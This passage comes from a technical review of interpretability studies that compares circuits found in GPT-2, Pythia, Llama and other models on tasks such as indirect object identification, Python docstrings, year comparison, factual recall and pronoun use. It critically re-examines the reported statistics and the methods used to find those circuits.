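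One result from the audit fits the second explanation. A feature labeled as relating to giving or offering, which responds strongly to "to", had a mean activation of 2.75 on successes and 1.19 on failures. This is expected if the model treats "to" after "the keys" as part of a description of the keys and not as introducing a recipient. The difference was no longer significant without the keys prompts, which also fits, although only 19 failures remained in that comparison.

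Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their 79.7% accuracy as within the range of the original study, but the original study's 99.3% comes from comparing only the two names. Without the keys prompts, their greedy accuracy is 92.5%, close to the rates that Haklay and colleagues measured, apparently with a similarly strict rule. GPT-2 small is still almost perfect when researchers compare only the names. For example, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a mean logit difference of 3.73 and a preference for the IO on every prompt in its sample.

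That sample doesn't test the keys effect, because its template puts "a" before the object. Wang and colleagues' templates also put "a" there, so "the keys" doesn't fit them either, although according to the audit its objects come from the original lists. The published circuit results therefore probably don't have this confound. Researchers who write their own prompts can easily introduce it, and the audit's recommendation to report results separately for each object is sensible.

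### Kisses, necklaces and basketballs

The object may also affect how well a circuit matches the model. That is one conclusion of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, who looked for the inputs on which three published circuits perform worst. Besides the indirect object circuit, they tested circuits for two other tasks:

- In the docstring task, a small four-layer model reads the definition of a Python function and the start of its docstring, a comment that describes the function's arguments in order. The model has to predict the name of the next argument. Heimersheim and Janiak found the circuit and report in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* that it recovers at most half of the model's performance.
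- In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with two digits above 32.

For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired every one of 1,000 clean prompts with every one of 1,000 corrupted prompts, for a million pairs. They ran the circuit on the clean prompt, used activations from the corrupted prompt for everything outside the circuit, and computed the KL divergence from the full model's output. As a control, they repeated the test with pairs that shared the place and object in the indirect object task, everything except the argument names in the docstring task, and the event and century in the greater-than task.

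| Task | Mixed pairs, mean | Mixed pairs, maximum | Matched pairs, mean | Matched pairs, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The matched figures are more reliable because some of the mixed ones are inconsistent with the outputs printed next to them. On one prompt, the full model and the circuit both rank "Allison" first, yet the reported divergence is 13.50. The top token in a vocabulary of 50,257 has a probability of at least 1 in 50,257, so it can contribute at most ln(50,257) = 10.8 to the divergence. The printed logits imply far less than that.

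Kisses and necklaces often appeared in the worst pairs for the indirect object task. The researchers suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. In the mixed pairs, the evidence for this is weak. Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six use the same clean prompt. The ten pairs contain six distinct clean prompts, of which three mention a basketball, two a necklace and one a kiss. All six have a woman's name as the indirect object and a man's name as the subject, while the corrupted prompts contain almost only men's names. Gender could therefore explain the pattern just as well as romance.

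The pattern is clearer in the matched pairs. The ten worst use ten different clean prompts, and seven mention a kiss or a necklace, compared with an expected 2.5 if the eight objects were equally likely to appear. Gender may still be a factor, since eight of the ten combine a man's name with a woman's. Rachel is the subject in four, so particular names may also matter, as they did with Lisa and Katie.

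The researchers also grouped all the mixed pairs by object and found that kisses and necklaces did especially badly at the extremes. But each object has only about 125 clean prompts, so the worst 0.01% of its pairs is about 12 pairs, which could all come from a single prompt. A better test would keep the names, place and corrupted prompt fixed and try all eight objects in turn.

The kind of error differs between the two sets. In eight of the ten worst mixed pairs, the circuit's top answer was "them", which a comparison of the two names would ignore. In all ten of the worst matched pairs, the circuit chose the subject while the full model chose the IO. The circuit picks the wrong name on these prompts, so the error can't come only from a preference for other words.

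### The "file" argument

Seven of the ten worst mixed pairs in the docstring task share one corrupted prompt, a function whose arguments include "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit's top answer was "file", although the clean prompt didn't contain it. The researchers hypothesize that components outside the circuit play a strong role and perhaps activate only on certain inputs. The cause could also be a token prior, since "file" is probably a common argument name in code, or the near-repetition in that one prompt.

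In the matched pairs used as a control, the circuit still matched the model poorly on some prompts, but "file" was not the top answer in any of the ten worst cases. In eight of them, the circuit's top answer was a different argument of the same function. "File" therefore doesn't explain the mismatch in general. The researchers looked for other patterns in the docstring prompts but couldn't confirm any statistically.

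### High years and round years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien introduced the greater-than task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). They score it by adding up the probabilities of all two-digit endings above the starting year and subtracting the probabilities of the other two-digit endings. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. Since the two sums can't total more than 100%, the model gave valid years at most 91% of the probability on average.

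The worst mixed pairs had high starting years such as 1694, which leaves only five valid endings, 95 to 99. The corrupted year always ended in 01, which leaves 98. The researchers suggest that this difference explains the large divergence. If the model spread its probability evenly over 5 endings and the circuit over 98, the divergence would be ln(98 ÷ 5) = 2.98. But the corrupted year also ended in 01 in the matched pairs, where the maximum divergence was only 0.60. High years may make the mismatch worse, but they can't explain the difference between the two sets of pairs. The event or the century must also matter, even though neither affects which number is larger.

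The matched pairs also reveal a token preference that the usual score doesn't capture. After 1520, the full model's top three endings were 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22. All six are valid, so they count equally toward the score. The model is apparently biased toward round years, and the circuit doesn't reproduce that bias. As with the bias toward "John", the omission matters for explaining why the model wrote "30" but not how it compares numbers.

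Tokenization also restricts which names and years can be used. Studies of the indirect object task keep single-token names, but Hanna, Liu and Variengien excluded single-token years because the prompt has to stop after the century. Dahiya and Blondin keep only years that split into a century and a two-digit number, and they locate that number separately in each prompt.

These precautions apply to one tokenizer at a time. Haklay and colleagues measured year-comparison accuracy of 100% for GPT-2 small and 0% for Llama-3-8B, a much larger model. Llama splits 1732 into "173" and "2", so two more digits presumably rarely followed a "17" token in its training data, and when a prompt ends in "17" the model generates whitespace instead. The 0% therefore isn't evidence that Llama can't compare years. A prompt ending in "173" would suit its tokenizer but test only the last digit.

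### Recalled facts and lucky guesses

Earlier researchers used activation patching to study how GPT-2 XL completes facts, and concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve a fact at the last token of its subject. Their 1,209 prompts came from the CounterFact dataset, and the model answered all of them correctly. But a model can answer correctly without recalling the fact, as in the Astrid Lindgren example.

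Saynova and colleagues checked the 1,209 prompts for two such shortcuts. They replaced the subject with a word such as "He" or "It" to see whether the model still ranked the same answer among its top ten. They also asked the model where a person's name is common. Together, the two checks flagged 510 prompts. A flag means that a shortcut was available, but the model may not have used it. In 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the predicted answer more likely, which is more direct evidence of shortcut use. Most of these prompts had revealing wording, such as "the language spoken is a mixture of".

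To separate the cases, they developed PRISM, a procedure that builds four sets of prompts for a given model:

| Set | How they selected the prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Well-known subject, correct answer, no shortcut flagged, same answer for at least five wordings | Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore |
| Heuristic | Invented name, one kind of shortcut flagged, same answer for at least five wordings | Hirashima Hideyoshi has a citizenship of Japan |
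| Guess | Obscure subject, answer appears for only one wording | Sonar Kollektiv originated in Russia |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentence whose next word isn't a name or number | Nara also enjoyed success in the singles |

The invented names are the main control, because no model can recall a fact about a person who doesn't exist.

Saynova and colleagues added noise to the subject and restored one activation at a time, using 1,000 prompts from each set. Only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the subject. The late layers at the last token mattered most for guesses and ordinary text. No location stood out for heuristics. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject reduced the answer's probability by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text. Patching results were broadly similar in two Llama 2 models.

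Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 heuristic prompts and 330 guesses. The middle-layer peak reappeared, although two thirds of the prompts came from sets without one. The results therefore still supported the original hypothesis for exact recall, but a peak in the average doesn't show that the model recalls the fact on every prompt. They don't claim that the earlier result came from such a mixture.

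The exact-recall set also uses real, well-known subjects, while the heuristic set uses invented names that probably split into unusual tokens. Confidence matters too, because prompts with low-probability answers showed larger effects at the last token. The 1,000 exact-recall prompts for GPT-2 XL are far from independent because they reword only 191 facts.

### Stereotype and recency in pronouns

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, tested whether models keep using the right pronoun for a person. In one example, a technician "thought that they had been having a bad day", and a customer "felt energetic; she had slept deeply". The model must fill the blank in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". Tracking the technician gives "they", copying the most recent pronoun gives "she", and following an occupational stereotype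 gives "he".

They compared only the probabilities of the pronouns because other words, such as "the", are sometimes more probable. This comparison avoids the problem that may affect the keys prompts. Accuracy in ten chat models ranged from 52% to 94% without the sentence about the customer and from 43% to 82% with it.

To separate the three explanations, they built three datasets in which two explanations predict the same pronoun and the third predicts a different one. They then searched six models for activation directions that, when copied from one prompt to another, change the answer as each explanation predicts, and found them for all three. When they tested each set of directions on the other datasets, the recency directions were clearly distinct, but the tracking and stereotype directions largely overlapped. The evidence for a separate influence is therefore strongest for recency.

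They also fitted a model that predicts pronoun probabilities by adding up the three influences. Its predictions had a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 to the actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. These are similarity scores, not shares of answers, though the paper describes them as explaining 91% to 99.5% of behavior. Stereotype alone reached 0.870 to 0.991, so the other two influences add little in some models.

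Trinley and colleagues conclude that tracking contributes little after testing versions of their formula with one or two influences removed. But the comparison is uneven because the formula gives recency and stereotype a separate weight for each pronoun, but gives tracking only one weight overall. The extra weights can absorb a general preference for a pronoun, which is unrelated to recency or occupations.

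They define a stereotype as the pronoun a model chooses for an occupation without any context, but that choice can also be a token prior. OLMo-2-1B chose "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse, so its choices show no difference between jobs. It still used context when given it, since it was right 72.5% of the time when the answer was "she" and there was no second person.

Llama-3.1-8B seems to prefer "they" instead. With a second person in the text, it was right 97.0% of the time when the answer was "they", 33.3% when it was "he" and 24.4% when it was "she". A model that usually answered "they" would produce this pattern, which the overall accuracy of 51.2% doesn't show. Occupational stereotypes don't explain it well, because without context the model chose "they" for only a few jobs. Subtracting each pronoun's average logit across the 60 occupations would separate a general preference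 for a pronoun from the part that depends on the job.

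## Whether different tokens and orders use different circuits

A bias toward "John" changes a model's score without changing how the model works out who received the drink. Whether the model does this differently for rare and common names, or for the two orders of names, is a separate question. Scores alone can't answer it, so researchers compare the circuits. Their results suggest that word frequency has little effect on the computation in the models they tested, but the order of the names probably matters in GPT-2 small.

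### Circuits for rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied word frequency in a task without names or grammar. Each prompt consists of five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. The model should then copy the sixth word. All the words are single tokens. The researchers drew each prompt's words from one of four frequency bands, matched for word length. Each band spans about a 3.5-fold range of frequencies in the training text. They also made a control set with words from all four bands, drawn in proportion to their frequency.

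Frequency clearly affected the smallest of their five Pythia models, whose accuracy rose from 30% on the rarest band to 67% on the most common. The four larger models scored at least 92.9% on every band.

To find the circuits, they used ACDC, an automated method that tries removing each connection and leaves it out if the model's output barely changes. They ran it three times for each model and word set, sampling new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

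The circuits for rare words were bigger in the four larger models, but the connections in a circuit depended only slightly on word frequency. In all five models, two circuits from the same frequency band had slightly more connections in common than two from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap was 38.5% of the combined connections within a band and 36.6% between bands, so repeating the search changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band.

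### Moving connections between bands

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences between circuits matter:

1. Keep only the connections that appear in the circuits for all five word sets.
2. Add the connections specific to one band.
3. Compare the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the other word sets.

The added connections do not seem to be specific to rare words, because in most models they helped almost as much with other words. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, so the gain on the other bands was 97% as large. This ratio was 81% in the smallest model and at least 92% in the other three. Adding the same number of random connections in Pythia-1.4B raised accuracy by only 1 point.

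The paper defines the added connections as those found for only one word set. But in every model, the gain from adding them, measured on their own band, equals the whole gap between the starting set and the full circuit, so the test probably added all of the circuit's remaining connections. If it did, the test shows that whole circuits work across bands but gives less evidence about the connections unique to one band.

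Requiring a connection to appear in all five circuits is too strict. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections that met this standard kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Connections found for at least three of the five word sets closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The search seems to find somewhat different connections each time, but most of those the task needs recur.

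Transfer was less even than these averages suggest. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the connections in the smaller circuits for common words. The model may use one mechanism for all words and need more parts of that mechanism for rare ones. They also found that the model's prediction settles 78–90% of the way through its layers for rare words and 61–72% of the way through for common words.

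In another test, they replaced the residual stream at the final position with the stream from a different prompt. The four larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This figure comes from the layer where the replacement worked best, near the end of each model. By then the stream may already contain the answer, so the result is weak evidence of how the model computed it.

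### How small a difference the tests could detect

A negative result is informative only if the tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task where the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six of these models, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers impaired only copying, and disabling the MLPs there impaired only the memorized answers.

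The same procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on one rule, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. This control shows that the tests can detect a large difference. Two similar ways of choosing a name might use many of the same heads and would be harder to tell apart.

On the copying task, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage as small as 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The measured advantage was 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider the advantage a product of the ablation method, because it wasn't significant under zero or mean ablation.

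That argument is weak for the larger models. Zero ablation reduced their accuracy almost to chance, leaving little to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was 4.8 to 6.9 points, larger than the original estimate but too noisy to be significant. A small frequency-specific effect therefore remains possible.

They repeated the main comparison on subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses "is" or "are" after a singular subject followed by a plural noun, or the reverse. Transfer between three matched bands was 94% to 99%, and only one of the five models had circuits that did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 points. Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger, so the size difference in the copying task may not hold for other tasks.

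### How GPT-2 small finds the IO in each order

To study the effect of order, Franco and colleagues developed ACC++, a method that traces why a head attends from one token to another in a single prompt. A head's weights determine pairs of directions, and its attention depends on how well the information at the two positions matches along them. ACC++ splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components and estimates how much each output contributes to the attention along each direction. It then removes the largest contributions one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend there. Repeating the process on the heads that wrote those signals traces the circuit back through the model without a corrupted prompt.

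Franco and colleagues then compared which connections and directions the circuits for different prompts use. In GPT-2 small, the prompts split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, with no clear subgroups for the 15 wordings. In Pythia-160M, the prompts formed many smaller groups according to their wording.

One BABA example is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. One S-Inhibition Head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and this match causes a Name Mover Head to attend from there to "Kelly".

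The "second item" signal would lead to the wrong answer for "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", where the IO comes first. In this ABBA prompt, the same Name Mover Head still copies the IO's name, but it relies on more general signals, such as one for tokens that "repeat or mirror a preceding element".

The signals reaching this head in the two orders have a negative cosine similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions. A single mechanism could also produce this result, because the position signal points to a different place in each order and the model could represent the two places as opposite values of one variable. A change of sign alone wouldn't create the two groups of circuits, because the comparison records which directions a circuit uses but not their sign. But if the model stored "first" and "second" along separate directions, a single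 mechanism could still produce two groups.

In GPT-2 small, only 63% of the signals had a verbal description that fit their strongest examples better than random text. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so parts of both circuits are missing.

Name order also matters in the multilingual model mGPT. Its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, even though the model used many of the same components for all four languages.

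### Transfer between ABBA and BABA

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) provides a transfer test for the two orders. Rai, Geva and Yao also propose a method that estimates how important each connection is for each prompt, groups prompts with similar importance patterns, and then finds a separate circuit for each group.

Rai and colleagues applied the grouping to ABBA prompts, BABA prompts and a passive version of the task. In GPT-2 small, most ABBA prompts fell into one group and most BABA prompts into another. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, ABBA and BABA prompts shared a group, and most of the passive prompts were in a different one. The number of groups was set to three in advance, so the method had to divide the prompts even if the model processed them all the same way.

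They also found a circuit for each order and measured its faithfulness on both orders. Each circuit contains 5% of the model's connections. The first row and the last two rows use a gradient-based estimate of each connection's importance, and the second row uses direct ablation.

| Model | ABBA circuit on ABBA | ABBA circuit on BABA | BABA circuit on ABBA | BABA circuit on BABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
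| GPT-2 small, estimated | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, ablated | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

In GPT-2 small, the ABBA circuit does much worse on BABA prompts than the BABA circuit does. The BABA circuit does as well or nearly as well on ABBA prompts as the ABBA circuit, and slightly better with direct ablation. The BABA circuit seems to contain most of the connections that the model needs for either order.

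The ABBA circuit for Llama also falls short on BABA prompts by 0.14. But it scores 0.85 on both orders, so it is probably a weaker circuit rather than one specialized for ABBA.

Rai and colleagues treat a failure in both directions as the strongest evidence of distinct mechanisms, because a one-way failure can mean that one circuit contains the other. Only 7 of the 136 pairs of prompt types they tested failed both ways, and the ABBA and BABA pair was not among them in any model.

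Replacing names with labels such as "Person X" did cause failures in both directions in all three models: the circuit for names failed on labels, and the circuit for labels failed on names. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit for labels scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. Different tokens can therefore require different circuits, although replacing names with labels changes more than the tokens. The answer now follows the word "Person", which also comes before both labels earlier in the prompt, so the model may be able to find the answer in another way.

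### Why the results don't conflict

The frequency study used only Pythia models and tasks that don't require choosing between two people, so its results don't rule out an effect of order in GPT-2 small. In that model, ACC++ and the grouping by Rai and colleagues both separate ABBA from BABA.

Pythia-160M's circuits vary with wording in the ACC++ study but transfer between frequency bands in the frequency study. These findings are compatible because a new wording changes the grammar around the names, while a change of frequency band leaves the structure of the copying task intact.

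The studies also compare circuits at different levels of detail. ACDC keeps or removes a connection at all token positions together. A transferred circuit can therefore still work if the model uses the same connection at another position or sends different information along it. For this reason, Bayat Makou and colleagues make no claim about whether circuits differ in their positions or in the features inside a component.

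ACC++ compares the information that heads receive. GPT-2 small's BABA circuit scores 0.93 on ABBA prompts even though the signals differ between the two orders, perhaps because the circuit keeps the necessary heads connected whatever information they carry. For the same reason, the shared group in Qwen and Llama shows that similar connections matter in both orders, but not that they carry the same signals.

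### Evidence for a distinct mechanism

A difference between two circuits means little until researchers know how much the circuit changes when they repeat the search. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches on the same band, yet the circuits performed almost equally well. Rai and colleagues report a 58% overlap between circuits found on two halves of a set of prompts of the same kind, compared with 30% between circuits for names and labels in GPT-2 small. However, their threshold for a failed transfer accounts only for variation in the test prompts. Repeating the search for each prompt type would show how much of a shortfall depends on which circuit the search found.

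For a transfer failure to be convincing, each circuit should work well on its own prompts and fail on the other's. The test should also keep only the connections that the search selected. Keeping every outgoing connection from a selected component, a common alternative, could easily hide a failure. In Pythia-1.4B, doing this raised the accuracy of the connections shared by all five word sets by 85 percentage points.

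Interchange tests can show whether two circuits represent information in the same form. Researchers copy a signal from an ABBA prompt into a BABA prompt, or the reverse. If the two orders share a representation, the model should respond to the copied signal as it would to one produced by the receiving prompt. Otherwise, the signal may have no effect or disrupt the answer.

Wang and colleagues already ran a test of this kind when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads. They replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt that reversed only the order of the first two names, and the model on average switched to the other name. This suggests that later heads use the position signal in much the same way in both orders, but it doesn't show how earlier heads mark the names. Moving the "second item" signal from "Kelly" to "Daniel" in the ABBA example would test the later heads more directly. If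 the Name Mover Head then attended more to "Daniel", that would show it can use the signal in ABBA prompts too.

### What pooling ABBA and BABA does to a circuit

Many search methods average each connection's importance over all the prompts and keep the connections with the highest averages. If a connection has an importance of 0.4 on BABA prompts and 0 on ABBA prompts, its average over a balanced set is 0.2, so it ranks below a connection with an importance of 0.25 in both orders. Opposite effects in the two orders can cancel completely, as they can across token positions. The pooled circuit may then lack connections that are necessary for one order.

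A circuit found on mixed prompts may also combine parts of two mechanisms, even if its faithfulness score is high. Rai and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 small by mixing indirect object prompts with a task of continuing a repeated sequence of names. The indirect object circuit scored only 0.24 on sequences, and the sequence circuit scored −0.47 on indirect objects. A circuit from an even mix scored 0.63 on both tasks, at least as high as each task's own circuit scored on that task.

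In the mixed circuit, 39% of the connections came only from the indirect object circuit, 32% only from the sequence circuit, and 27% from both. Someone who saw only the faithfulness scores could easily mistake the mixed circuit for a single mechanism.

The effect of pooling is less clear for ABBA and BABA. The pooled circuit for GPT-2 small scored 0.40 on ABBA prompts and 0.76 on BABA prompts, while the separate circuits for each order scored 0.59 and 0.85. But every circuit's score on the pooled test set is close to its score on BABA prompts alone, so BABA prompts may dominate the pooled data, and this uneven mix may explain the low ABBA score.

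Balancing the two orders is still the right way to estimate the role effect. When looking for a circuit, it is safer to search each order separately, repeat both searches, and test every circuit on both orders before combining the circuits. Wang and colleagues used both orders to find the 26-head circuit, so their description may combine two ways of identifying the IO.
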